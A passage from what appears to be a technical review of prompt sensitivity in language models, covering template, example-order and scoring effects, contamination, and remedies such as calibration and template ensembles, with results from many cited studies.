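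The standard deviation was zero, which would normally suggest perfect robustness, because the answer did not depend on the review. The same LLaMA-2 model with chat tags scored 24.65% on the four topics of AG News, again with a standard deviation of zero, when Pecher and colleagues compared label probabilities. When they searched its written answers instead, it averaged 75.5% under the instruction templates, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The model could classify the news texts, and its accuracy depended on the template, but label-probability scoring showed neither. Perhaps the tags led the model to begin its reply with some other token, so the probabilities of the label words at that position carried almost no information about the text.

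### Floor and ceiling effects

Constant answers are an extreme case of a floor effect. When a model scores no better than a program without any skill, a worse template can hardly lower its accuracy, even if many answers change. The invented sentiment model from the discussion of label bias illustrates this. Its log-odds for "positive" have a mean of +d for positive reviews and −d for negative ones, and a new template adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every review:

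| Distance of each mean from zero (d) | Accuracy without a shift | Loss of accuracy | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 points | 43% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 12.4 points | 41% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 19.0 points | 34% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.2 points | 3% |

With d = 0, the model cannot distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so it scores 50% under both templates, even though the shift changes more answers than in any other row. A moderately good model loses the most accuracy, so a researcher who compares it with a poor model may conclude that the poor one is more robust.

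A ceiling effect occurs when the items are so easy that the model answers nearly all of them correctly under every template. In the last row, very few answers change, so the model really is steady on these reviews. But the test cannot show how it would handle reviews closer to the boundary between the classes.

Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023) encountered a floor effect in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*. They gave six instruction-tuned models sentences that mention two entities, such as a person and an institute, and asked how the two were related. The models answered each item once by choosing from a list of relation labels, such as "employee of", and once by choosing among multiple-choice options written as full sentences. The researchers used several wordings of each instruction and measured performance by the F1 score, which balances missed relations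 against false ones.

On the Re-TACRED dataset, Alpaca-7B had an F1 score of 42.7 with the multiple-choice questions and 18.5 with the relation labels. The standard deviation across instructions was also lower with the relation labels, at 2.1 compared with 4.0. Ni and colleagues warned against interpreting this drop as greater robustness because they considered Alpaca's scores on the relation labels about as low as random selection.

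A researcher can detect most floor effects by comparing accuracy with the majority-class level and counting how often the model predicts each class.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

Suppose a new template corrects a model's answers to 150 of 1,000 items but makes 150 previously correct answers wrong. Accuracy stays the same, even though 30% of the answers have changed between right and wrong.

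How much can cancel out depends on the accuracy. For accuracy to stay at a, a model must lose as many correct answers as it gains. It cannot lose more correct answers than it had or gain more than it had wrong, so

flip rate ≤ 2 × min(a, 1 − a)

If accuracy stays at 95%, at most 10% of the items can have flipped, but if it stays at 60%, up to 80% can have. Equal accuracies are therefore fairly good evidence of stable answers when the model is nearly always right, but poor evidence when it is often wrong.

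Cancellation can also occur with examples in the prompt, but templates with opposite label biases make it likely. In the invented sentiment model with d = 1, let template A add 0.75 to the log-odds of "positive" and let template B subtract 0.75:

| Reviews | Correct under A | Correct under B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.0% | 59.9% |
| Negative | 59.9% | 96.0% |
| All, if half are positive | 77.9% | 77.9% |
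| All, if 80% are positive | 88.8% | 67.1% |

Switching from A to B changes 36% of the answers on the balanced set, all from "positive" to "negative". Half of these changes are corrections and half are new errors, so accuracy on that set stays the same. For a company whose customers mostly write positive reviews, the same switch would lower accuracy by almost 22 points.

Reporting accuracy for each class would reveal opposite label biases like these, but not changes that cancel out within a class. Detecting those requires comparing results item by item.

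### Variation that needs examples

A zero-shot test cannot detect a model's sensitivity to which examples a few-shot prompt contains, how many come from each class, or what order they are in.

Lu and colleagues took four examples from SST-2, two of each class, and tested all 24 possible orders of them in the prompt, keeping the template the same. They used versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with between 0.1 and 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

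No order of the examples worked well for every model. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. The orders' results on the 2.7-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a rank correlation of only 0.05. Accuracy often varied less with larger models, but this depended on the dataset. For the largest GPT-3, the reported standard deviation was 0.6 points on SST-2 and 7.3 on Subj, a set of subjective and objective sentences. Lu and colleagues tested that model with only 24 prompts per dataset because of the cost. In their tests with GPT-2, adding examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

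Most of the failing orders led the model to predict one label far too often. Lu and colleagues used this to choose better orders without any additional labelled data. They had the model write artificial texts, classified these texts under each order, and calculated the entropy of the predicted labels:

entropy = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of texts that received label v. The entropy is highest when the labels are equally common. For the largest GPT-2 on SST-2, choosing orders with high entropy raised mean accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. Calibration also raised accuracy in their tests but left a large variation between orders, so a constant label bias cannot be the whole explanation.

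More recent models are less sensitive to order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5-nano and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of examples and tested each set in ten orders on 500 items. They calculated the standard deviation across orders for each set, then averaged over the sets. To measure the effect of the choice of examples, they changed the set and kept the order fixed.

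| Model | Deviation across orders | Deviation across sets of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5B | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Average over all results | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |

These deviations are much smaller than the swings Lu and colleagues found, though the models, datasets and numbers of examples all differ. Li and colleagues used at least eight examples per prompt and did not test the largest commercial models.

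Some of the remaining variation may be noise. If all orders were equally good and each pair of orders had a flip rate of f, the standard deviation across orders on n shared items would be about √(f / 2n). With 500 items, a flip rate of 14% would produce Qwen2.5-7B's 1.2 points. GPT-5-nano's 2.3 points would require a flip rate above 50%, and the DeepSeek model's 3.6 points would require one above 100%, which is impossible. At least some models are therefore still sensitive to order.

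If the effects of example order and choice are independent, their average deviations combine to √(2.0² + 2.3²), or about 3 points. Someone who picked and ordered examples at random would face roughly this much variation even with a fixed template. This does not affect users who never include examples, but it matters to researchers testing whether examples make a model more robust. An experiment that changes only the template measures how much examples reduce sensitivity to the template, but misses the variation that the examples introduce.

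Examples can introduce other kinds of variation. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) keeps the order of the examples fixed and moves the whole block to different parts of the prompt. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions for models that accept images, reports that performance depends on whether the most relevant example comes last, which is a recency bias. Researchers were still developing methods for reordering examples, such as *PLR*, in 2026.

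### Familiar instructions

A test may also hide sensitivity to wording if its instructions resemble those in the model's training data. To investigate this in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) collected 319 new instructions from 36 graduate students in language processing. The students wrote instructions they would use themselves in a zero-shot prompt.

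Sun and colleagues compared the new instructions with familiar ones from the collections used to train the models. They used MMLU and 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a smaller version of BIG-bench, and scored the answers by label probability. The main comparison used 20 of the new instructions for MMLU and ten for each of the other tasks. The table gives mean accuracies on MMLU and on the multi-class tasks, which have a fixed set of categories. The standard deviation between instructions is in brackets.

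| Model | MMLU, familiar | MMLU, new | Multi-class, familiar | Multi-class, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 48.1% (0.3) | 47.5% (0.9) | 55.6% (0.7) | 52.1% (5.4) |
| Flan-T5-11B | 53.2% (0.2) | 52.7% (0.8) | 58.7% (0.5) | 55.9% (5.5) |
| T0++ | 48.3% (0.9) | 48.5% (0.9) | 42.0% (2.1) | 41.4% (2.4) |
| Alpaca-7B | 41.9% (0.6) | 39.7% (2.2) | 32.1% (2.2) | 16.4% (3.5) |
| Alpaca-13B | 47.8% (0.5) | 47.0% (0.8) | 36.7% (1.8) | 22.7% (7.5) |

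The new instructions made little difference on MMLU but halved Alpaca-7B's accuracy on the multi-class tasks. Flan-T5-11B lost only 2.8 points on those tasks, but its standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 5.5 points. A researcher who tested Flan-T5-11B only with instructions from its training collection would have concluded that wording hardly mattered.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the average loss. For the largest Flan-T5, the loss is 6.9 points in the introduction but 2.2 points in the results table when the four groups of tasks are weighted equally. The average loss across models is over five points in the text, but the five losses in the table average 3.8. The averages may cover different tasks. The table is the safer source because it shows the results for each group.

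The two sets of instructions differ in specificity as well as familiarity. The familiar ones were general, such as a request to pick a category for a text, and Sun and colleagues reused them for every task of the same type. The students wrote theirs for particular tasks, except on MMLU, where they wrote general instructions for multiple-choice questions. This difference may explain some of the additional variation on the multi-class tasks.

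A further experiment suggests that familiarity with an instruction affects performance. Sun and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B with several kinds of instructions on seven BIG-bench datasets. On average, the model did better with a familiar instruction for a completely different task than with a correct but new one, provided that both tasks required the same form of answer. The model may have inferred the task from the item and its options, and used the instruction mainly to identify the form of the answer.

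Sun and colleagues suggest that MMLU was less affected because instructions for multiple-choice questions are similar. In Flan-T5-11B, the internal representations of prompts with new instructions were closer to those with familiar instructions on MMLU than on the other tasks. Across individual instructions, though, this distance was only weakly related to the loss of accuracy (p = 0.08). Model size did not seem to help, as the gap between familiar and new instructions stayed about the same for versions of Flan-T5 from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

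Ni and colleagues' comparison extends the finding to familiar tasks. Their six models had all trained on question answering but, as far as the researchers knew, not on relation extraction. When Flan-T5-11B classified the Re-TACRED items as multiple-choice questions, its F1 score was 66.8, with a standard deviation of 1.3 between instructions. When the prompts used relation labels instead, the score fell to 49.8 and the standard deviation rose to 3.8. Across five sizes of Flan-T5 and four datasets, the standard deviation was higher with the relation labels in 17 of 20 comparisons. The three exceptions came from models with fewer than a billion parameters, which also performed poorly. But the full sentences in the multiple-choice version may be easier to understand than the relation labels, whatever the model has trained on.

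### Task contamination

A model can become familiar with a task from the task's data as well as its instructions. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish two ways training data can compromise a test. The training data can include the test items and their labels, which is test-data contamination, or other solved items from the same task, which is task contamination. A model with task contamination has not seen the test answers, but it has learned from examples that a zero-shot test is supposed to leave out.

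Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3 and its successors, on 16 classification datasets. For each model, they compared results on datasets released before its training data was collected with results on datasets released afterwards. The models were more likely to beat the majority-class baseline on the older datasets, in both zero-shot and few-shot tests. The newer datasets do not seem to have been harder in general, because the accuracy of fine-tuned models was unrelated to the year of release.

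They also asked the models to write training items for each task. Three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could do this for SST-2, a dataset that many studies of prompt sensitivity use. They found no sign of contamination in 51 combinations of a model with a newer dataset, and the model scored significantly above the majority-class level in only one of them.

This last result is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems. The open models in the study scored near the majority-class level even on older datasets, so the 51 failures may in many cases reflect weak models. The change between two versions of GPT-3, davinci-001 and davinci-002, is better evidence. Accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which a general improvement in following instructions would not explain.

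Li and Flanigan also searched Alpaca's public fine-tuning data and found eight solved examples of the SST-2 task. Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher on SST-2 than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But it also gained 24.2 points on CREPE, a dataset for which they found no solved examples. Either the search missed some examples, or much of the improvement had other causes.

Li and Flanigan did not vary the templates to measure sensitivity, but contamination could plausibly reduce it. A model that has learned from many labelled film reviews can recognise the task from the review alone, so an underspecified prompt affects it less. The same model might be much more sensitive when a company asks it to sort complaints into the company's own categories.

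### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, such as adding many multiple-choice questions to the training data of a model that will later be tested on MMLU. They regard training on the test data as malpractice, but not training on the test task.

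Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured accuracy. Newer models appeared to score higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After the researchers adjusted for training on the test task, accuracy depended on computation in the same way for both groups. The newer models' apparent advantage therefore came largely from better preparation for this kind of test.

The same preparation may partly explain why results on MMLU are stable. Sun and colleagues' new instructions barely changed accuracy there, and Pecher and colleagues' instruction templates gave standard deviations below one point for LLaMA-3.1-8B. A model trained extensively on questions with four lettered options, a standard format, may need little help from the prompt. Neither experiment compared models with and without such training, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, a low spread on MMLU does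 not reliably predict the spread on a task with an unusual set of classes.

Developers now look for more than identical text when they check for copied test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The additional checks are needed because paraphrased test items can escape string matching and test content can enter training through datasets derived from a benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of earlier research. But even a thorough search does not rule out training on the test task, since a model can be trained on the same format with entirely different questions.

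### Whether the steadiness extends to new templates

Training can make a model robust in general or only with templates seen in training. In either case, its results vary little across familiar templates. With new templates, a model that has learned to ignore irrelevant wording should remain steady, but one that relies on familiar phrases should become less accurate or more variable.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, T0++ handled new instructions well on one type of task and poorly on another. On the question-answering tasks from BIG-bench Lite, it averaged 54.1% with familiar instructions and 54.7% with new ones, with a standard deviation of about four points in both cases. On tasks with two classes, new instructions lowered its accuracy from 66.1% to 54.7% and raised its standard deviation from 2.1 to 4.3 points. Robustness to new wording on one type of task is therefore weak evidence of robustness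 on another, even for the same model.

Sun and colleagues also tried to train robustness directly. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase instructions, then placed a few trainable vectors before the model's input and left its own weights unchanged. Training adjusted these vectors to make the correct answer more probable and to reduce the difference between the model's output probabilities under the original and the paraphrased instruction. The table shows accuracy on BIG-bench Lite:

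| Model | Familiar, before | New, before | Familiar, after | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 56.1% | 51.9% | 55.9% | 53.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | 47.6% | 42.9% | 47.9% | 46.6% |

The gap between familiar and new instructions shrank from 4.7 to 1.3 points for Alpaca-7B and from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5-3B. The students' instructions were not among the training paraphrases, so the improvement extended to wordings the models had not been trained on. Training on paraphrases was not enough by itself. Vectors trained without the term that penalises differences between paraphrases had almost no effect, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on the paraphrased data lowered Flan-T5-3B's accuracy with new instructions by more than nine points.

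Such a test becomes less useful over time. Sun and colleagues published their instructions, so a model trained since then may have seen them. To check whether a current model is robust to unfamiliar instructions, a researcher has to write new ones, preferably for a task whose classes are also new.

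## Zero-shot and few-shot results on the same models

Examples can supply information that a zero-shot template lacks, but they also add sources of variation, such as their order. To find out which effect is larger, a researcher has to measure the sensitivity of the same models with and without examples. FormatSpread's main results don't allow this comparison because every prompt contained one or five examples.

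The table summarises five comparisons, two of which come from papers with a different main subject. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) examines whether published improvements to few-shot prompting persist when the template changes. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) studies how the prompt affects measurements of social bias.

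| Study | Models and tasks | Prompts | Examples | Scoring and measure | Effect of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | four Qwen1.5 models, 7 to 110 billion parameters; CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge | 12, differing mainly in wording | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | written answers; PromptSensiScore | lower for all four models, with the largest drop at the first example |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, base and instruction-tuned; MMLU | the original and 20 variants of each kind | 0, 1, 2, 3 | answer probabilities; POSIX | lower for all four models, but only slightly for one when the template changed |
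| Hida and colleagues | 12 open models, 1.3 to 13 billion parameters; BBQ | 9 formats | 0, 4 | label probability; highest score minus lowest | smaller gap in 41 of 60 cases, larger in 18 |
| Pecher and colleagues | six LLaMA models; SST-2, AG News, MMLU | 10 underspecified and 10 instruction templates | 0, 2 per class | label probability and string matching; standard deviation | from a large decrease to a large increase |
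| Voronov and colleagues | 21 open models, 1 to 70 billion parameters; SST-2, DBPedia, AG News, TREC | 10 random templates for each set of examples | 0, 2, 4 | label probability; standard deviation | often higher, but the few-shot figures include variation between sets of examples |

### The first example

Zhuo and colleagues found that few-shot examples made all four Qwen1.5 models less sensitive to the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, PromptSensiScore fell noticeably. The score often falls because a model makes fewer errors, but that can explain little of this drop because accuracy hardly improved.

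Larger models gained more from additional examples. On CommonsenseQA, the four models were about equally sensitive without examples, but the larger ones became less sensitive than the smaller ones as the number of examples grew.

Chatterjee and colleagues also found that the first example usually had the largest effect. These are their POSIX values on MMLU when only the template changed:

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 |
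|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

For base Mistral-7B, an index of 1.22 means that switching templates typically changed the probability of a token in the answer by a factor of e^1.22, or about 3.4. With one example, the factor was only about 1.2. For the instruction-tuned version, even three examples lowered the index by only a quarter.

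One example also reduced the index for paraphrased questions, by between a third and three-quarters depending on the model. Further examples made almost no difference.

Some of the decline may come from the format of the answers. An example demonstrates replying with an option marker, which can make that kind of reply likely under every template. The index does not separate this effect from more consistent choices between the options.

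### Social-bias tests

Hida and colleagues used 2,016 questions about gender from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes. In one item, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The correct answer is "Not enough information" unless another sentence identifies the person who took the notes.

Eight of the nine formats combined one of four instructions with upper-case or lower-case option letters, and the ninth had no instruction. The four examples came from a different category of stereotype, and Hida and colleagues replaced the words that might suggest a stereotype. They calculated five scores for each model: accuracy on ambiguous and on clear questions, a bias score for each type, and a measure of whether the model gave different answers to opposite questions.

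On clear questions, few-shot examples reduced the gap in Llama-2-13B's accuracy between the best and worst formats from 11.4 to 2.7 points. On those questions, they also reduced the gap in its bias score, which can range from −100 to 100, from 34.1 to 7.5.

On ambiguous questions, few-shot examples made the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B steadier in accuracy but less steady in bias score. The gap in accuracy fell from 15.6 to 6.1 points, while the gap in the bias score rose from 4.6 to 12.5.

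Some of the smaller gaps are probably floor effects. OPT-13B's accuracy gap on clear questions fell from 4.7 to 1.7 points, but its average accuracy with examples was 33.7%, about the same as guessing among three options. When asked two opposite questions about the same situation, such as who was the secretary and who chaired the board, it gave the same answer 97% of the time.

### Exceptions in the LLaMA results

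Pecher and colleagues wrote that examples gave the greatest improvement in accuracy and reduction in standard deviation "across all models and datasets". But their own results include clear exceptions. The table gives some of the mean accuracies for underspecified templates under label-probability scoring, with the standard deviation across templates in brackets:

| Dataset and model | No examples | Two examples per class |
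|---|---|---|
| SST-2, LLaMA-3.1-8B instruction-tuned | 84.8% (4.0) | 95.1% (0.4) |
| SST-2, LLaMA-2-13B instruction-tuned | 84.3% (5.1) | 91.9% (3.9) |
| SST-2, LLaMA-3.1-8B base | 69.2% (7.3) | 75.1% (20.0) |
| SST-2, LLaMA-3.2-3B base | 82.6% (5.1) | 56.6% (11.6) |
| AG News, LLaMA-2-13B instruction-tuned | 61.6% (3.8) | 75.5% (1.4) |
| AG News, LLaMA-2-13B base | 60.5% (7.6) | 76.8% (1.3) |

Adding few-shot examples nearly eliminated the variation in results for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on SST-2 but almost tripled it for the base version. With examples, base LLaMA-3.2-3B lost 26 points of accuracy and its results varied more.

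Label bias may explain the loss. Base LLaMA-3.2-3B would score 51% by calling every sentence positive. If it scored 51% on eight templates and 79% on two, the mean and standard deviation would almost exactly match its results with examples. The average label probabilities are also consistent with a bias toward "positive". With examples, they are 0.112 for "positive" and 0.048 for "negative", compared with 0.0044 and 0.0036 without examples.

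The examples made both label words more than ten times as probable, while accuracy fell sharply. This is an exception to the pattern in Pecher and colleagues' results, where templates with higher label probabilities generally gave higher accuracy. Accuracy with examples was still only 57.9% after contextual calibration. Either the empty string gave a poor estimate of the bias, or the bias differed between reviews.

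Adding examples changed almost nothing for the instruction templates on SST-2 and AG News, which is puzzling. For base LLaMA-3.2-3B on SST-2, the mean accuracy went from 77.59% to 77.58% and the standard deviation from 11.89 to 11.85. The average probability of "negative" went from 0.17554 to 0.17568. The other models' label probabilities on these two datasets barely changed either.

Four labeled reviews in the prompt would normally change a model's probabilities by more than this, even if they did not improve its accuracy. An error in building the prompts could have left the examples out or made them ineffective. Until someone repeats the test, these figures are weak evidence about the effect of adding examples to an instruction.

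### More variation with examples

Voronov and colleagues built their templates by combining short labels such as "input:" and "sentiment:" with different separators. They scored the answers by label probability. Some of their mean accuracies are below, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model and dataset | No examples | 2 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, SST-2 | 72% (9) | 77% (16) | 83% (16) |
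| Falcon-7B, DBPedia | 50% (6) | 40% (21) | 49% (18) |
| Falcon-7B, AG News | 75% (6) | 51% (20) | 60% (19) |
| OPT-30B, SST-2 | 79% (6) | 64% (17) | 79% (14) |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 instruction-tuned, SST-2 | 83% (7) | 90% (9) | 91% (12) |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 instruction-tuned, DBPedia | 50% (6) | 64% (5) | 65% (2) |
| Llama-3-8B instruction-tuned, SST-2 | 77% (12) | 87% (13) | 91% (10) |

The standard deviation rose considerably for Falcon-7B and OPT-30B, both base models. This is more surprising because Voronov and colleagues had dropped four models whose accuracy did not consistently improve with examples in a preliminary test. Variation changed less consistently in the two instruction-tuned models.

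Unlike the zero-shot figures, the few-shot figures include variation caused by the choice of examples. Each zero-shot figure comes from ten runs, one per template, while each few-shot figure comes from 30 runs, with ten templates for each of three random sets of examples.

If the variation from templates and the variation from examples are independent, their variances add. Suppose Falcon-7B's deviation between templates on AG News stayed at 6 points with two examples added. The choice of examples would then have to contribute √(20² − 6²), or about 19 points, to produce the observed 20. That is large, but the published averages do not rule it out. The result therefore shows that adding random examples to a random template may produce more variation than adding none, but not that examples made the model more sensitive to the template itself.

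### Why the comparisons disagree

The number of examples from each class is one likely reason. Voronov and colleagues picked examples at random, and two examples can cover at most two of the four topics in AG News or the 14 in DBPedia. Even on SST-2, two random examples belong to the same class about half the time. A model that favours the labels in its examples will then predict the others too rarely. Pecher and colleagues avoided this imbalance by including two examples from every class.

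Voronov and colleagues' results for other scoring methods support this explanation. With two examples on DBPedia, Falcon-7B scored 40% when they compared the label probabilities directly. Contextual calibration raised this to 80%, and the channel method, which compares the probability of the text given each label, raised it to 76%. The model could therefore distinguish many topics that direct comparison missed. However, calibration only reduced the standard deviation from 21 points to 17, while the channel method reduced it to 6.

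The effect of examples also depends on how complete the prompt already is. Pecher and colleagues' MMLU results allow a comparison of instructions, examples and both together:

| Model | Neither | Examples only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B instruction-tuned | 51.2% (20.7) | 66.7% (2.4) | 68.9% (0.7) | 69.4% (0.2) |
| LLaMA-2-13B instruction-tuned | 45.6% (15.2) | 48.5% (13.2) | 55.6% (0.8) | 56.9% (0.3) |
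| LLaMA-2-13B base | 37.6% (12.3) | 45.8% (14.6) | 41.6% (2.2) | 57.4% (0.4) |

For the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, either an instruction or examples alone removed most of the variation, so adding the other helped little. Both LLaMA-2-13B models became steady only with the instruction. In the base version, examples raised accuracy much more when the prompt also contained an instruction. The instruction templates all ended in "Answer:", which may explain some of their advantage.

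Other changes to a prompt can still affect results when it includes instructions. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers, including Habba and colleagues (2025), who created the DOVE dataset, also found large effects with well-specified prompts, although often from larger changes to them.

Instruction tuning seems to help models use examples in some of these experiments, but it does not explain all the results. In Pecher and colleagues' SST-2 results, examples reduced variation in the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B and increased it in the base version. In Chatterjee and colleagues' results, base Mistral-7B became much steadier with one example, while its instruction-tuned version hardly changed. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ, but they show that examples do not always help instruction-tuned models more than base models.

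The scoring rule can reverse the result even for the same model and templates. These are results for instruction-tuned models with underspecified templates in Pecher and colleagues' experiments:

| Dataset, model and scoring rule | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, LLaMA-3.1-8B, label probability | 84.8% (4.0) | 95.1% (0.4) |
| SST-2, LLaMA-3.1-8B, string matching | 14.2% (15.4) | 58.1% (22.1) |
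| MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B, label probability | 51.2% (20.7) | 66.7% (2.4) |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B, string matching | 39.2% (16.5) | 63.9% (3.9) |
| AG News, LLaMA-2-13B, label probability | 61.6% (3.8) | 75.5% (1.4) |
| AG News, LLaMA-2-13B, string matching | 6.6% (10.1) | 43.1% (22.3) |

On SST-2, the examples reduced the standard deviation under label-probability scoring and increased it under string matching. Without examples, LLaMA-3.1-8B rarely wrote a recognisable label under any template, so its accuracy was mostly near zero. The examples probably taught it to write the labels under some templates but not others, which raised both the mean accuracy and the standard deviation. An instruction without examples worked much better under string matching, with an accuracy of 91.3% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

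The ranking of scoring rules can also depend on whether the prompt includes examples. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight instruction-tuned and base-family models with two examples, using either label probabilities or exact matching of written answers.

The eight models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had one to nine billion parameters. For all eight, results varied more between formats with written answers than with label probabilities. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation averaged 16 points with exact matching and 1.5 points with label probabilities.

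In Hua and colleagues' zero-shot tests, by contrast, the same model varied far more under label-probability scoring than with a judge. The two results are compatible. Few-shot examples in the same format as the item show the model where the answer belongs, so the label probabilities at that position become more meaningful. Exact matching still rejects a correct answer with extra words, while a judge would accept it.

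### Varying the formats of the examples

The examples in a few-shot prompt normally share the format of the test item. In *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025) proposed giving each example a different format. Their method, Mixture of Formats, adapts an idea from computer vision, where training on images in varied styles can stop a model from associating a style with a class. They also prompt the model to rewrite each example's question and answer in another format.

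Ngweta and colleagues report that the method made various models less sensitive to format and improved overall performance. But the method also includes a rewriting step, so any improvement over ordinary few-shot prompts may not come from the mixed formats alone. With mixed formats, the model also sees less consistent examples of how to write its answer, which could affect scores under strict string matching.

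### Combining templates and correcting label bias

Another option is to use several templates for every item. Voronov and colleagues' Template Ensembles average each label's probability across templates and choose the highest. With two examples on SST-2, an ensemble of five templates raised Falcon-40B's accuracy from 79% to 93% and reduced the standard deviation from 17 points to 1. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73% to 81%, but its standard deviation only fell from 17 points to 16. Using five templates requires five runs per item instead of one.

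Using a single good template takes less compute once the search for it is complete, but the template may not work as well on another model. Voronov and colleagues compared each model's ten best templates out of 30. Only a few pairs of models shared seven or more, while random selections would share about three on average. Adding examples also changed which templates were best, so a template chosen in a zero-shot test may be a poor choice for a few-shot test.

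Seleznyov and colleagues compared five remedies on 52 tasks from Natural Instructions, with ten formats per task. Their baseline prompt included two fixed examples, so the experiment shows what the remedies add to a prompt with examples, but not how well they work without them.

| Remedy | How it works | Result compared with two examples alone |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | subtracts each label's average log-probability over a batch of items | higher accuracy for all eight models, significantly lower spread for six |
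| Template Ensembles | averages label probabilities across formats | significantly lower spread for four models, but lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | penalises answers whose probability changes when random tokens in the input change | worst average ranking for classification quality |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | trains a small set of added weights | much higher accuracy, but significantly lower spread for only one model |
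| The same fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | also penalises different outputs for different formats | lower accuracy and higher spread than fine-tuning without the penalty |

Ensembles lost accuracy because one bad format sometimes distorted the average. Batch Calibration did best overall, but it works by making the predicted classes more evenly balanced, which is a mistake when the true classes are unbalanced.

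The invented sentiment model from the discussion of label bias, with mean log-odds of +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, illustrates the problem. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the average log-odds are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, even though the template has no label bias. Batch Calibration subtracts this 0.8 from every review:

| Reviews | Correct before calibration | Correct after calibration |
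|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 57.9% |
| Negative | 84.1% | 96.4% |
| All, if 90% are positive | 84.1% | 61.8% |

Seleznyov and colleagues tested this weakness by reducing the tasks to samples in which 90% of items belonged to one class. Batch Calibration's performance declined more than any other method's, and its average ranking fell below that of the ordinary few-shot prompt.

### Training on several formats

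Fine-tuning on varied formats has worked better in other experiments. Chatterjee and colleagues trained base Llama-2-7B on FLAN, a collection of tasks with many multiple-choice questions and templates. The model's zero-shot POSIX value for template changes on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.23, less than half the base model's value with three examples. The same training lowered Mistral-7B's POSIX value from 1.22 to 0.67. But it did not reduce either model's sensitivity to paraphrases or spelling errors, so the benefit seems to be specific to the kind of variation in the training data.

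*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) examines a larger change, asking the same question in formats that require different types of answer, such as choosing an option, filling in a blank or writing a free response. Training GLM4 and Llama-3.1 models on several of these formats made their answers more consistent, and additional multiple-choice training alone could not explain the gains. Larger models were more robust but still answered many more questions correctly in at least one format than in all of them.

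That finding is compatible with the weak results of fine-tuning in Seleznyov and colleagues' comparison, which measured how much accuracy varied when the punctuation, spacing and option markers changed. Consistency across types of answer is a different property, and a model can improve on it by learning to express the same knowledge in a less familiar form.

### Larger models and reasoning models

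All the direct comparisons of zero-shot and few-shot sensitivity used models from 2024 or earlier. Few-shot tests by Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that larger models have less variation left for examples to remove. On ten of their tasks, the average spread with two examples was 16.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, but 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The two larger models' spreads still reached eight to ten points on some tasks.

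Most of these remedies need access to a model's probabilities, so for the two larger models Seleznyov and colleagues replaced the averaging in Template Ensembles with a majority vote on the written answers. The vote reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task without reducing accuracy. The average spread fell to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1.

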